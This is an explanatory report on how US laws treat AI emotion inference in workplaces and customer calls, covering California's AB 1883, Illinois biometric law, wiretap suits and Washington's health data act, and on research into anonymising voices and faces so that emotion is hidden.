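The bill's history leaves unclear whether employers may infer emotions for safety reasons. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026), an analysis for an April hearing, describes a version that allowed safety tools only if their AI made no inferences about emotions. CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) collects the official summaries of successive versions. One later summary listed safety as an exemption, and the next one dropped it. Barnes & Thornburg takes the stricter view that a safety tool must not make the prohibited inferences. An employer that infers emotions for safety reasons is therefore taking a legal risk.

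The exemption for defence and aviation is clearer. It covers developing aircraft for US airspace and developing products or services for national security, military, space or defence purposes. But it applies only to operations governed by a federal statute, regulation or binding contract, and only where the employer reasonably needs the tool to comply. For example, a missile manufacturer could not rely on the exemption to score its switchboard staff.

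### A $500 penalty and who can claim it

California's Labor Commissioner, who enforces the state's employment laws, can investigate violations, issue citations and sue. Public prosecutors can also sue. Either can ask a court to order the employer to stop the violation, and can seek punitive damages and legal costs.

The penalty is up to $500 for each violation, but the Act does not specify how to count violations. Barnes & Thornburg point out that counting them per employee, per use or per incident would produce very different totals. A call centre with 100 agents who each handle 40 calls a day would owe at most $50,000 if each agent counted as one violation, but up to $2 million a day if each call did.

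Employees probably cannot sue under the Act. California Hospital Association's *AB 1883* reports that amendments in the Senate Appropriations Committee removed their right to sue. One subsection still mentions "an employee" recovering a penalty, apparently left over from the earlier text. Employees may instead try to use California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets workers sue on the state's behalf for many breaches of the Labor Code, which now includes AB 1883.

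If those routes fail, enforcement depends on officials with other priorities. The California Assembly's May analysis, *AB 1883* (2026), says that the Labor Commissioner deals mainly with wages and hours, and that enforcing the bill could cost the office millions of dollars. An earlier version of the bill would have required the Commissioner to enforce the ban, but the final Act only authorises the Commissioner to do so.

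### How the bill shrank

AB 1883 began as a much broader restriction on workplace surveillance. The March version would have banned tools that incorporated face recognition, emotion recognition or gait recognition, which identifies or assesses people by the way they walk, with some exceptions. The version the Assembly passed in May still covered inferences from gait, inferences about union activity, and some uses of face recognition. It also protected independent contractors and gave workers a right to sue. The Senate cut all of that and limited the remaining ban to tools that use AI. It then passed the bill 29 to 9, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1883* (2026), and the Assembly accepted the changes 56 to 8.

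The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, used call centres as its main example of emotion recognition. It told the committee that MetLife and the health insurer Humana had used software to check that agents sounded happy and receptive. Supervisors received a report on which agents had needed the most prompting. The federation also argued that such software may misread speech from other cultures as "aggressive", which is a serious concern given the evidence of racial and cultural errors in emotion inference. The campaign group Oakland Privacy added that California's general privacy law does not cover public employers or small companies.

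Business groups, including the state's Chamber of Commerce, objected that the bill would stop useful tools, such as software that detects shouting or calls for help, in-vehicle systems that detect unsafe driving, and tools that flag inappropriate behaviour towards customers. Local governments feared that courts might apply the bill to ordinary security cameras, identity badges and messaging programs.

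The final text addresses most of these objections. A camera or badge reader that infers no emotions is legal. An alarm can respond to loud noise without inferring anger, and a program can find insults in a transcript without estimating the speaker's mood. The businesses' objection is stronger for products that detect misconduct by inferring anger, since the Act forbids these unless the safety clause applies. But the harm that the unions described came from the same kind of product, and a supervisor can still listen to a call after a customer complains.

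### Voiceprints and face scans in Illinois

Illinois gives people a much stronger right to sue, but the right covers biometric identifiers, not inferences about emotion. Under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, before a company collects a voiceprint, a scan of face geometry or another covered identifier, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and how long it will keep it, and must get the person's written consent. If a company violates these rights, the person can claim $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly, without proving any further harm.

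The Act does not mention emotions, so a claim over an anger score depends on how the software produced it. A few dozen averages of pitch and loudness are probably too coarse to identify anyone. But a learned representation is a list of numbers that might distinguish one caller from another as well as reveal anger. Similarly, when facial software places dozens of landmarks on a face, a plaintiff can argue that those landmarks amount to a scan of face geometry.

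In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the Act covers only data capable of identifying a person. The plaintiff lost because Facebook could not identify people without accounts from the strings of numbers it had made from their faces. In *Delgado v. Meta Platforms*, the plaintiff alleges that Meta collected her voiceprint without proper consent. The judge applied the same test and let the case continue. Neither ruling depended on whether the company wanted to identify the person, so a supplier that only wants to measure anger may still be liable.

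In *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI*, filed in December 2025, Katelin Cruz alleges that she attended an online meeting where another participant used Fireflies, an AI meeting assistant, although she had no account and had never agreed to its terms. She also alleges that the software created a voiceprint to tell the speakers apart. If so, a meeting program could break the Illinois law by labeling speakers, even if its mood scores are legal. Large companies still face Illinois claims, including a suit against Walmart in August 2026, but an allegation that a company collected biometric identifiers does not prove that it did.

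The Act also has a large gap because it exempts financial institutions subject to the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which has its own privacy rules. Most banks and many insurers therefore fall outside the Illinois law, although they run some of the largest call centres.

### When a supplier listens to the call

Legislators wrote wiretap laws to stop people from secretly listening to others' conversations. Callers now use these laws against call-analysis software because the company analysing the call is often an outside supplier they have never heard of.

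The California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) forbids anyone to record or eavesdrop on a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone in it. It also forbids outsiders to learn the contents of a call in progress. Plaintiffs can claim $5,000 for each violation. A company's participation in its own call does not legally count as wiretapping, so many cases depend on whether its supplier is a tool of the company or a separate listener.

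California's federal judges disagree about how to decide this, as FBT Gibbons' *CIPA Litigation and the “Technological Capability” to Violate California’s Privacy Laws* explains. Some ask whether the supplier actually uses the calls for its own purposes. If it doesn't, they treat it much like a tape recorder that the company has switched on. Others ask only whether the supplier is *capable* of using the calls that way.

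The choice of test mattered in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Ambriz v. Google, LLC*. Misael Ambriz alleged that Google had used its Cloud Contact Center AI to wiretap his call to Verizon's customer service. The judge dismissed the first complaint but let him amend it, and in February 2025 she allowed the new version to proceed. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) warns suppliers that the mere capability to use callers' data may be enough for such a case to proceed.

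The case has not settled what counts as consent. MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026) reports that Google asked the court to dismiss another set of amended claims. The plaintiffs replied in August that Google could not rely on the privacy policies of the companies whose representatives took the calls.

In *Valencia v. Invoca*, AT&T customers allege that Invoca's software recorded and analysed their calls without consent. Farley and Saladrigas (2026), in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, write that the alleged eavesdropping consisted of spotting phrases, analysing the conversation with AI and detecting sentiment. In November 2025, Judge Hernán Vera of the Central District of California found that the customers had sufficiently alleged that Invoca used the calls for its own purposes, according to Bloomberg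 Law's *AT&T Subscribers Advance Invoca Suit Over Recorded Client Calls* (2025). Farley and Saladrigas add that the ruling agrees with decisions from two other federal districts in California. In one of these, *Busby v. Invoca, Inc* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss a similar claim against Invoca.

These rulings came at an early stage, when a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so they do not establish that any supplier broke the law. They also do not make emotion inference itself illegal, since a supplier could still detect sentiment if every caller consented.

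### The dentist's telephone

In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental, LLC* (2026), a challenge to the same kind of software under federal law failed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. Megan Lisota had called her dental clinic several times about appointments. The clinic used a RingCentral telephone system supplied through Heartland, which handles administration for dentists. Lisota alleged that RingCentral's AI listened to the calls, transcribed them and analysed callers' tone to help businesses "understand a person's emotional state during a conversation". She said nobody had told her about it.

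Judge Lindsay Jenkins accepted that Lisota had a right to sue, because the secret listening she described resembled a long-recognised form of privacy invasion. But the federal Wiretap Act exempts a provider of communication services that intercepts calls "in the ordinary course of its business". Lisota argued that a telephone company does not need AI to connect a patient to a dentist. The judge replied that RingCentral sells more than a connection, since it advertises an "AI-powered business communications platform" that it could not supply without listening to and analysing the calls.

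On this reasoning, a supplier improves its legal position by making emotion analysis a central feature of its product and advertising it to businesses. This does little to protect callers, who are unlikely to read the advertisements. Lisota raised a similar concern, arguing that the companies' position would leave the exemption without any limit. In July, the judge answered that a limit plainly exists and that these facts fall well within it, as Busch reports in *U.S. judge dismisses lawsuit against DSO*. Earlier cases support some limit, because courts have refused to apply the exemption to email and social media companies that scanned private messages to target advertising.

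The January dismissal allowed Lisota to amend her complaint, and she did. The judge dismissed the amended complaint with prejudice on 24 July, so she cannot file the claim again, according to Becker's Dental's *Judge dismisses AI lawsuit against Heartland Dental*.

In California, a supplier's ability to use calls to improve its own products can make it an eavesdropper. The judge in the Illinois case, *Lisota*, instead considered this use at least "incidental" to providing the telephone service, and so part of RingCentral's ordinary business. The courts differed largely because the statutes differ. Lisota sued only under federal law, which requires the consent of only one party to a call. Farley and Saladrigas expect future plaintiffs to choose courts where they can add a claim under a state law such as CIPA.

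*Lisota* may also protect fewer suppliers than it appears to. Both sides agreed that RingCentral was a communication service, because it runs the telephone system. A company that only analyses calls carried by someone else's system would have to prove that it is a communication service too.

Plaintiffs have since sued over software used in meetings and restaurants. *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) describes two suits from July 2026. One alleges that the note-taking program Granola secretly captured the words of a meeting participant who had never used it. The other alleges that SoundHound's ordering system answers restaurants' phones and transcribes callers without their knowledge. The second suit relies on a section of CIPA about mobile and cordless phones that applies even if the conversation was not confidential, so a caller who only orders food could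 have a claim.

The California legislature also passed SB 690 in August 2026, a bill that limits private claims against businesses over pen registers, which are devices that log whom a person contacts. According to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026), the bill leaves other CIPA claims available, which would include those over call analysis.

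Wiretap laws offer less protection when a company analyses a recording after the call. The federal Act and California's ban on learning the contents of a call apply while the call is in transit. If callers have agreed to be recorded and the company scores their emotions overnight, as Budapest Bank did, there may be no interception to sue over.

### Voice stress and lies

An older California law, Penal Code section 637.3, comes closer to regulating emotion inference. It forbids anyone in the state to examine or record a person's "voice prints or other voice stress patterns" to judge whether that person's statements are true, unless the person first gives express written consent. Someone injured by a violation can claim actual damages or $1,000, whichever is greater. Police officers are exempt.

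Whether section 637.3 applies depends on the purpose of the analysis. It covers an insurer that measures a claimant's stress to find out whether the claimant is lying about a car accident, but not a call centre that measures stress to help an agent calm a caller. The section could therefore apply to some uses of products such as iOCO's and not others, because the company markets them for both fraud detection and customer service. Consent has to be in writing, so a recorded announcement would not satisfy the rule.

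Because the section mentions voiceprints, it could be read to cover identity checks. When a caller gives a name and software compares her voice with a stored voiceprint, the software is arguably testing whether her statement is true. A company would reply that the section is about lie detectors, and that checking someone's identity is a different activity. The section's wording gives the caller a reasonable argument, but accepting it would make ordinary voice verification unlawful without written consent.

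### Health inferences in Washington

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most businesses in March 2024, is the clearest state protection against depression scores. It covers information that identifies a consumer's past, present or future physical or mental health. It also covers information that a company uses to associate a consumer with a health condition, even if an algorithm derived it from data unrelated to health. A shop that ran Kintsugi's free depression model on its customer calls would therefore be collecting consumer health data, even if the customers talked only about late deliveries.

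A company needs the consumer's consent to collect such data, unless it needs the data to provide something the consumer asked for. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent, and sharing the data with another company requires separate consent. The word "associate" also protects people whom the software labels wrongly. A company that uses a false depression score has still connected the person with an illness, even though the score does not identify their true state of health.

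The Act would probably not cover a score of "angry", because anger is not a health condition. It also excludes people acting as employees and some data that federal health and financial privacy laws already regulate. Consumers can sue through Washington's consumer protection law, but they must show an injury to their business or property. A customer who paid more because of a depression score could show this, but one who only felt humiliated by it probably could not, and would depend on the state's attorney general to bring a case.

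### The complaint against HireVue

People can also complain to the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices anywhere in the country. In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked it to investigate HireVue. At the time, HireVue's software analysed candidates' faces and voices in recorded interviews and rated qualities such as their "emotional intelligence". EPIC alleged that this was unfair because candidates could not know how the secret algorithms scored them, and because the results might be biased. It also alleged that HireVue deceived people by denying that it used facial recognition.

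The Commission has announced no action against HireVue, but the company said in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing candidates' faces because this added little to its analysis of their words. EPIC's complaint and wider criticism of the product may have contributed to that decision, but HireVue's explanation makes it hard to tell how much.

Job applicants in Illinois sued HireVue as well, alleging that it had scanned their face geometry during interviews without the consent that the state's biometric law requires. In 2024 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. The applicants could sue HireVue themselves, whereas EPIC could only ask the Commission to act.

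### One call, law by law

Suppose that in January 2027 a customer in Chicago calls a clothing retailer about a refund, and an agent in Sacramento answers. A message announces that the company may record the call for quality purposes. An outside supplier's software analyzes the call live, transcribing the conversation and scoring each speaker's anger.

Under AB 1883, the retailer may not score the agent from her tone or her words. If it does, it faces a penalty of up to $500 or a multiple of that, but the agent would probably have to ask the Labor Commissioner to act. Scoring the customer is legal under AB 1883 unless the retailer uses the score to monitor the agent and a court reads the words "an individual's" broadly. From July 2027, another new California law will also forbid the retailer to dismiss or discipline the agent solely on the basis of an automated system's output.

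Under Illinois's biometric law, the customer has a claim only if the software created a voiceprint or something else that could identify her. If it did, the announcement was not enough, because she never agreed in writing. The retailer could also argue that its software ran outside Illinois, since courts apply the law only to conduct that took place mainly in the state. The agent, who was in California throughout, would find it very hard to use this law.

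*California's wiretap law.* The announcement mentioned recording but neither the supplier nor the emotion analysis. Farley and Saladrigas warn that such standard wording may not suffice when a third party analyses the call live. The customer would have to persuade a court that CIPA protects a caller from another state. The agent faces a different obstacle, because she may have consented to the analysis in her employment papers. (Illinois has an eavesdropping law of its own, but it has exceptions for some business monitoring.)

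Under the federal Wiretap Act, the retailer can consent to the interception because it is a party to the call, so the customer would probably lose even if the supplier did not qualify for the exemption in *Lisota*. One party's consent is not a defense if the purpose of the interception was to commit a crime or another legal wrong.

An anger score alone does not break California's voice stress rule. If the retailer used a feature to assess whether the customer was lying about the refund, it would need her written consent first. Because the rule applies to any person or entity "in this state", her living in Illinois may matter less here than under the wiretap law.

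Washington's health data law does not apply to the anger scores, but it could apply if the software also estimated whether the customer was depressed. The law protects Washington residents and anyone whose health data a company collects in Washington, and it defines "collect" to include inferring. A customer in Chicago might therefore have a claim if a supplier in Seattle calculated her depression score there, provided that the company does the kind of business in Washington that the law covers. The agent would have no claim, because she was at work.

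## Can a recording be altered to hide emotion as well as identity?

The retailer in Sacramento could alter the customer's voice before its supplier receives the call. Software can hide who she is, how she feels, or both, but most tools that hide identity are designed to keep emotion. The most thorough method with published measurements transcribes the speech and reads it out in a synthetic voice. This removes nearly all the emotion from the tone, although the words may still show that she is angry.

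### Replacing the speaker

Speaker anonymisation changes a recording so that nobody can recognise the speaker, while the words stay intelligible. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*, describe a typical system:

1. One network turns the recording into a sequence of numbers that represents the sounds of the words.
2. A second program measures the pitch from moment to moment.
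3. Another network condenses the voice into a speaker representation, a list of 512 numbers that differs from one speaker to another.
4. The system discards that list and makes an artificial one. It finds the 200 voices in a separate collection that are least like the speaker's, picks 100 of them at random and averages them.
5. A synthesiser combines the words, the original pitch and the artificial speaker representation into a new recording.

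The altered recording sounds like a different person saying the same words. It keeps the original pitch, so it also keeps much of the original tone.

Pitch also helps to identify people. Everson and Ostendorf (2026) point out in *Preserving Prosody in Speaker Anonymization* that average pitch and speaking rate carry information about the speaker. Some systems therefore alter the pitch, for instance by multiplying the pitch of each speech sound by a random number between 0.6 and 1.4. Some of the same features of the voice convey both identity and emotion, so developers have to decide how much of the tone to keep.

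To test a system, researchers act as an attacker who has some recordings of a known person and wants to find that person among the anonymised ones. A program scores how similar two voices are and counts them as a match if the score is above a threshold. It can miss a genuine match or wrongly match two different people, and raising the threshold makes the first mistake more common and the second less common. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where both mistakes are equally likely. An attacker who guesses has an equal error rate of 50 per cent, so a rate closer to 50 per cent means better privacy.

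### The VoicePrivacy Challenge

Since 2020, researchers have compared anonymisation systems in a competition called the VoicePrivacy Challenge. Thirteen teams submitted 36 systems to the 2024 edition. The rules required each system to conceal the speaker's identity without distorting the words or the emotion. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, called this "protecting linguistic content and emotional states", by which they meant keeping emotion recognisable. One purpose was to let call centres send anonymised calls to outside companies for analysis.

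The organisers used a speech emotion recogniser and the IEMOCAP collection, 12 hours of conversations between ten actors, to measure how much emotion survived. They calculated the share of clips that the software labelled correctly for each of four emotions (anger, happiness, sadness and neutral), then averaged the four shares. Guessing would give 25 per cent. The table compares four of the systems with unaltered speech.

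| Recording | Equal error rate for speakers | Words wrong | Emotions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 4.6% | 1.85% | 71% |
| Voice conversion with an emotion extractor (T9) | 34.5% | 2.4% | 61% |
| Neural audio codec trained to keep emotion (T10-2) | 40.4% | 3.2% | 60.8% |
| Random mixture of voice conversion and re-speaking (T8-5) | 41.3% | 3.2% | 47% |
| Transcription and re-speaking (T8-1) | 49.5% | 3.75% | 30.6% |

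T9 extracts emotional features from the original speech and feeds them to a synthesiser trained to reproduce the original emotion. A supplier that received T9's output would find it much harder to identify a caller, but could recognise her anger nearly as well as before. The codec system kept almost as much emotion and appeared to protect privacy better, but it did not fully comply with the rules for testing privacy, so its equal error rate may overstate that protection.

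The emotion figures probably understate how much emotion a determined analyst could recover. For each system, the organisers retrained the speaker-recognition attacker on anonymised speech, but they used an emotion recogniser trained only on unaltered speech. That is a reasonable way to test whether ordinary software can still use the recordings. But when the emotion score falls, the recording may still contain emotion in a form the recogniser was not trained to detect.

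Tomashenko and colleagues write that keeping emotion in a recording is generally considered compatible with the GDPR, provided that nobody can link it back to the individual and it does not reveal sensitive health information. A call centre would struggle to meet either condition, because its calls usually come with an account number and anger detectors use much the same features of the voice as depression detectors.

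*The VoicePrivacy 2026 challenge evaluation plan* (Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, 2026) again asks for systems that preserve emotion, now in several languages. *LiveAnon* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that anonymises speech as the person talks, and counts better preservation of emotion among its advantages. *StreamVoiceAnon+* (2026) lists call centres and online mental health counselling among the settings that need live anonymisation, and argues that losing emotional cues makes communication less effective. A counsellor needs to hear distress, but if the counselling platform also runs emotion software on the anonymised audio, the software can detect that distress too.

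### New faces with the old expressions

Developers of face anonymisation also often preserve expressions while hiding identity. *Now You See Me, Now You Don't* (Egin, Tangherloni and Dantcheva, 2026) describes a system that replaces the face in a video of someone talking. It generates a new face of the same apparent age, gender and race, then uses the original video to give that face the original person's expressions. The system is intended to let other software, such as expression recognition, analyse the altered video.

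In *Face anonymization preserving facial expressions and photometric realism*, Celona, Bianco and Schettini (2026) added a dense set of landmarks to an existing face-replacement program so that it would keep expressions more accurately. They criticise earlier methods for neglecting expressions, which matter for uses such as medical or emotional analysis.

Such methods benefit from the fact that identity and expression change at different speeds. *Facial Expression Recognition with Controlled Privacy Preservation and Feature Compensation* (2024) explains that a person's identity stays much the same from frame to frame, while an expression comes and goes. Splitting video into slow and fast components does not perfectly separate the two, so the researchers removed signs of identity from both components and then compensated for some of what the expression recogniser had lost.

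A company could use any of these tools to share footage of a meeting without showing its employees' real faces. An emotion-recognition product could still score the emotions on the new faces, and a manager who knew when each employee had spoken could match the scores to the employees.

### Stronger attackers

An equal error rate above 40 per cent suggests that the speaker is well hidden, but the rate depends on the attacker. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (2025) therefore measures privacy by the lowest error rate that any attacker achieves. Its participants attacked seven anonymisation systems, including T10-2 and T8-5. Four of the seven had error rates above 40 per cent against the organisers' own attacker, but only about 20 per cent against the best new attackers.

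*VoxGuard* (Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2025) argues that the equal error rate is the wrong measure because it assumes an attacker who has to make a decision about every recording, including the doubtful ones. A real attacker can set a very strict threshold and act only on near-certain matches. The paper therefore fixes the false-positive rate (the share of strangers that the attacker wrongly accepts) at a very low level and counts how many genuine matches the attacker still finds.

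The researchers tested this on real speech they had anonymised with B5, a baseline system from the 2024 challenge. The attacker used a speaker recogniser that the researchers had trained further on anonymised speech. The recogniser compared each anonymised clip with either the average of the known person's clips or the most similar one alone.

| Known clips | Comparison | Equal error rate | Matches found at 0.1% false positives | Matches found at 0.01% false positives |
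|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Average | 36.3% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 30 | Most similar | 35.1% | 19.3% | 18.8% |
| 200 | Average | 36.5% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 200 | Most similar | 20.8% | 58.7% | 52.8% |

With 30 known clips, the attacker who uses the most similar clip and the attacker who uses the average have almost the same equal error rate, but the first finds far more matches at low false-positive rates. Suppose each compares one anonymised clip with 10,000 other customers. At the threshold for the equal error rate, either would wrongly match about 3,500 of them, so the list of matches would be useless. At a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent, each would wrongly match about one, but the first attacker would find the right customer 19 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent for the second.

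The figures for 0.01 per cent are imprecise because each test used 100,000 pairs of recordings, half of them from different speakers, so that rate corresponds to only five false matches. The figures for 0.1 per cent, which corresponds to 50 false matches, show nearly the same gap. The results also mean that a company with many old recordings of a customer is much better able to recognise her than someone with only one.

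Tsaprazlis and colleagues also tried to recover the speaker's gender and accent from anonymised speech. Comparing how similar two recordings were gave results close to random, but a simple classifier trained for the task identified both attributes almost perfectly. A tester who used only the first method would have concluded that the system hid gender and accent.

The near-perfect result needs some caution because the researchers chose replacement voices with particular attributes. If those attributes matched the original speakers', the replacement voices themselves would have revealed the answer. The researchers did not test emotion, but their result still shows that an attack may fail because it is weak rather than because the defence is good.

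### Identification by profile

Someone who cannot recognise a voice may still identify the speaker from a combination of ordinary facts. Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026) studied this risk in *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, using recordings of 72 celebrities. They gave each speaker a profile made up of gender, one of three age groups, one of 29 accents (approximated by nationality) and one of six types of profession. They then counted how many speakers shared each profile, since a person with a unique profile is the easiest to single out.

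Twenty-eight of the 72 speakers had a unique profile based on four true facts about them. The researchers then used software to infer these facts from each speaker's recordings. It was right about gender 99 per cent of the time, but about profession only 60 per cent. These errors reduced the number of unique profiles to 23. But they also split some of the larger groups, so the number of speakers who shared a profile with fewer than nine others rose from 52 to 58.

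The researchers then simulated an attack. The attacker inferred a profile from one clip of each speaker and compared it with profiles inferred from other, unaltered recordings of the same 72 people. If several people matched, the attacker picked one at random. The attack identified 33 per cent of speakers from unaltered clips and between 18 and 29 per cent from anonymised ones, depending on the anonymisation system. Random guessing would identify 1.4 per cent.

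Even wrong inferences can help identify someone if the software makes the same mistake each time. For example, if it always labels a speaker's Irish accent as Scottish, that label still links her recordings.

The paper reports an even higher success rate, up to 42 per cent, when the attacker matched anonymised clips against people's true attributes. That figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. A correct match would require all four inferences to be right, but the software identified the correct age group in only 36 per cent of clips for that system.

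The attack was easier than a real one in some ways, since the attacker knew that every speaker was among the 72. But it was also weaker than it could have been, because the attacker's software had trained only on unaltered speech and accepted only exact matches. Accepting partial matches would probably identify more people.

Rahman and colleagues note that the 2024 challenge systems were designed to preserve emotion, and that any attribute that survives anonymisation can become part of a profile, although they did not include mood in their own profiles. Suppose a call centre removes the names of 1,000 callers but keeps what its software inferred about each of them: one of 2 sexes, 5 age bands, 10 accents and 4 habitual moods. There are 2 × 5 × 10 × 4 = 400 possible profiles, so an average of 2.5 callers share each one. Without mood, there would be 100 profiles and an average of 10 callers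 in each.

If the callers were spread across the profiles at random, about 82 of them would each have a unique profile, compared with almost none if the call centre left out mood. Real callers would be spread less evenly, so many might share the most common profile, while an elderly man with a rare accent could have a unique one even without a mood label. An employee with access to the customer list might then work out who he is and learn that he usually sounds sad.

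### Converting an emotional voice to a neutral one

Hiding emotion would remove the mood from that profile and also protect callers whose names the company already knows. *Emotionless* (Aloufi, Haddadi and Boyle, 2019) was an early attempt to let people use voice assistants without revealing their feelings to the company that runs them. The system splits speech into pitch, the spectral envelope (the distribution of energy across frequencies, which shapes the sound of the voice) and a noise component. It changes these features to resemble neutral speech and rebuilds the recording.

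The system learns the conversion with a CycleGAN, a pair of networks in which one turns emotional speech into neutral speech and the other does the reverse. Training rewards them for output that two other networks cannot distinguish from real recordings, and penalises them if a clip passed through both comes back changed. The system therefore does not need recordings of the same person saying the same sentence both ways.

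The training and test clips came from RAVDESS, a collection in which 24 actors speak two fixed sentences with different emotions. The researchers converted about 40 angry or happy clips that they had kept out of training. An emotion recogniser's accuracy fell by 96 per cent, but Google's speech recogniser got 35 per cent of the words wrong in the converted speech. Speaker recognition hardly changed, so the method did not hide the speaker's identity.

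*Emotion Filtering at the Edge* (Aloufi, Haddadi and Boyle, 2019) describes a similar system running on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and reports that it reduced emotion recognition by about 91 per cent. A home device could therefore filter emotion from a spoken command before sending it anywhere.

The *Emotionless* experiment is weak evidence that its filter would hide emotion from a determined company. It used few clips and only two sentences, and the paper does not report retraining the emotion recogniser on converted speech. A company that knew its customers were using the filter could run its own labelled recordings through it and train a new recogniser on the output.

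Simpler edits, such as changing a recording's pitch or tempo, have an even clearer weakness, because someone who knows that a clip is 10 per cent faster than the original can slow it down again. *Exploring Audio Editing Features as User-Centric Privacy Defenses* (Soumik, Mithsara and colleagues, 2025) proposes making both changes with ordinary phone apps, which people already know how to use, and concludes that this hides emotion effectively. Its tests assumed that the attacker would know which app the speaker had used, and included attempts to reverse the edits.

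### Transcribing and re-speaking

T8-1, a system in the 2024 challenge, removes tone differently. The speech recogniser Whisper turns the recording into text, and the speech synthesiser VITS reads the text aloud in another voice. In the challenge's tests, the emotion recogniser's average score fell from 71 to 30.6 per cent, only 5.6 points above guessing, and the recogniser almost never detected sadness. The word error rate rose from 1.85 to 3.75 per cent, so the speech stayed far more intelligible than in the *Emotionless* experiment. The equal error rate for speakers was 49.5 per cent, so the system also hid identity almost completely from the challenge's attacker.

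The organisers did not retrain the emotion recogniser for this system either, but that matters much less here. The synthesiser receives only the text, so the new recording cannot contain anything about the speaker's pitch, pace or loudness. Even an attacker who retrained the recogniser on thousands of re-spoken calls could learn no more about a caller's feelings than they could from the transcript. Voice conversion cannot guarantee this, because it carries some of the original sound into the new recording. Re-speaking discards the original sound, so it should also remove signs of illness in the voice, though not those in the words.

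The word errors were counted on clean audiobook recordings, and a noisy phone call would probably produce more. The emotion scores were measured on recordings of actors. Neither test shows how well the system would work on a phone call from an angry customer with a bad connection.

Developers of anonymisation systems usually regard this loss of tone as a defect. A sarcastic "great" and a sincere one look the same in a transcript, so a re-spoken complaint might sound like praise. Everson and Ostendorf added a component to restore some of the original intonation, and listeners in their tests understood the intended meaning more reliably.

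The random mixture in the table, T8-5, is a poor compromise for someone who wants to hide their feelings. For each utterance, it uses either re-speaking or a voice conversion that keeps more emotion, and its score of 47 per cent is an average over the two. During a long call, some of the customer's sentences would lose their original tone completely, but others would keep much of it, and a company would need only a few of the latter to tell that she was angry.

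Software can also remove emotion gradually. *Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?* (2026) describes adding random noise to the speaker representation. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a system's output can depend on one person's data, and more noise tightens it. As the noise increased, the emotion recogniser got worse at identifying expressive emotions and better at identifying neutral speech, so the voices were becoming more neutral. At every setting, fewer than 8 per cent of the words were wrong, and measured speech quality barely changed.

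That loss of emotion was a side effect of the noise. When the researchers instead replaced the speaker representation with one from a real person, emotion recognition stayed largely stable. The noise also made voices inconsistent. At the strongest settings, two clips of the same person were no more alike than clips of different people, which could make a conversation confusing to listen to.

### Training a network to forget emotion

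Some systems do not need to produce a recording. A voice assistant could send only a learned representation, the list of numbers that its network computes from the sound, and developers can try to remove emotion from that list. They train two networks against each other. An encoder produces the list, and an adversary learns to predict the emotion from it. As the adversary improves, training changes the encoder to make the prediction harder. A third component keeps the list useful for its purpose, such as recognising the words. A common method, gradient reversal, applies the adversary's learning signal to the encoder with the sign flipped.

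The weakness is that the encoder learns to defeat only one adversary. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech software, reports that the removal is often incomplete and that a new classifier trained afterwards can still recover the hidden attribute. The depression detector that Yeh and colleagues trained to discard identity, for example, could still recognise most familiar speakers. Much of the work the survey reviews tries to remove gender or identity, but the same problem could affect emotion.

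A low score by the original adversary shows only that the training worked as intended. A fair test would freeze the encoder, train a new attacker on many labelled examples of its output, and measure how well that attacker does.

### Hiding expressions and pulses

Researchers have applied a related idea to faces. A door-entry system has to identify people but doesn't need to detect whether they are happy. *Learning Emotional-Blinded Face Representations* (2020) shows that the numbers a network learns for recognising people also contain significant information about their expressions. The researchers then trained representations designed to leave out this information. Expression recognition became significantly less accurate, while software could still verify identity and classify gender and ethnicity almost as well as before.

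An employer that stored only these representations could check who entered the building without recording their moods. This would not protect the camera's video, which still shows the employee's face. The representations also reveal gender and ethnicity, so they would do little to prevent identification by demographic profile.

Other methods change the video itself. *A method to Suppress Facial Expression in Posed and Spontaneous Videos* (2018) describes an algorithm that reduces an expression directly in each frame, without building a separate model of the face or learning that expression beforehand. The researchers had previously suppressed smiles in videos of four people. In 2018 they extended the method to sadness and anger and used two larger collections, BU-4DFE and AM-FED.

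They developed it partly to improve face recognition, because expressions can make a face harder to match. Making an employee's face neutral could therefore make her easier to identify. To hide both her feelings and her identity, a company would need to replace her face and give the new one a neutral expression instead of copying hers. None of the face-replacement systems described above does this, although developers would need to change only what drives the new face's movements.

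Researchers have also explored removing physiological signals from video, such as the slight colour changes that reveal a person's pulse. This may work against existing software but fail once the software is retrained. For example, heavy video compression hides some of the pulse, but software trained on compressed video can recover part of it. A filter designed for privacy might do better, but researchers would need to test it against retrained software too.

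### What the words still reveal

None of the voice methods deliberately changes the words, so a customer who says "I'm furious, and this is the third time I've called" still reveals her anger, even in a neutral voice. Aloufi and colleagues recognised in 2019 that a company could analyse the sentiment of the words instead, and they planned to filter the content of speech as well.

Filtering content is harder than changing a voice. Tomashenko and colleagues report that most current methods only remove names and similar details, and that an attacker may still infer sensitive facts from the rest of the sentence. Removing the customer's and retailer's names from her complaint would leave her anger just as obvious. Software could rewrite the sentence as "I have called three times about this", but an agent hearing this might not realise how urgent the problem was. The record would also no longer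 contain what she said, which could matter if the call ended in a dispute.

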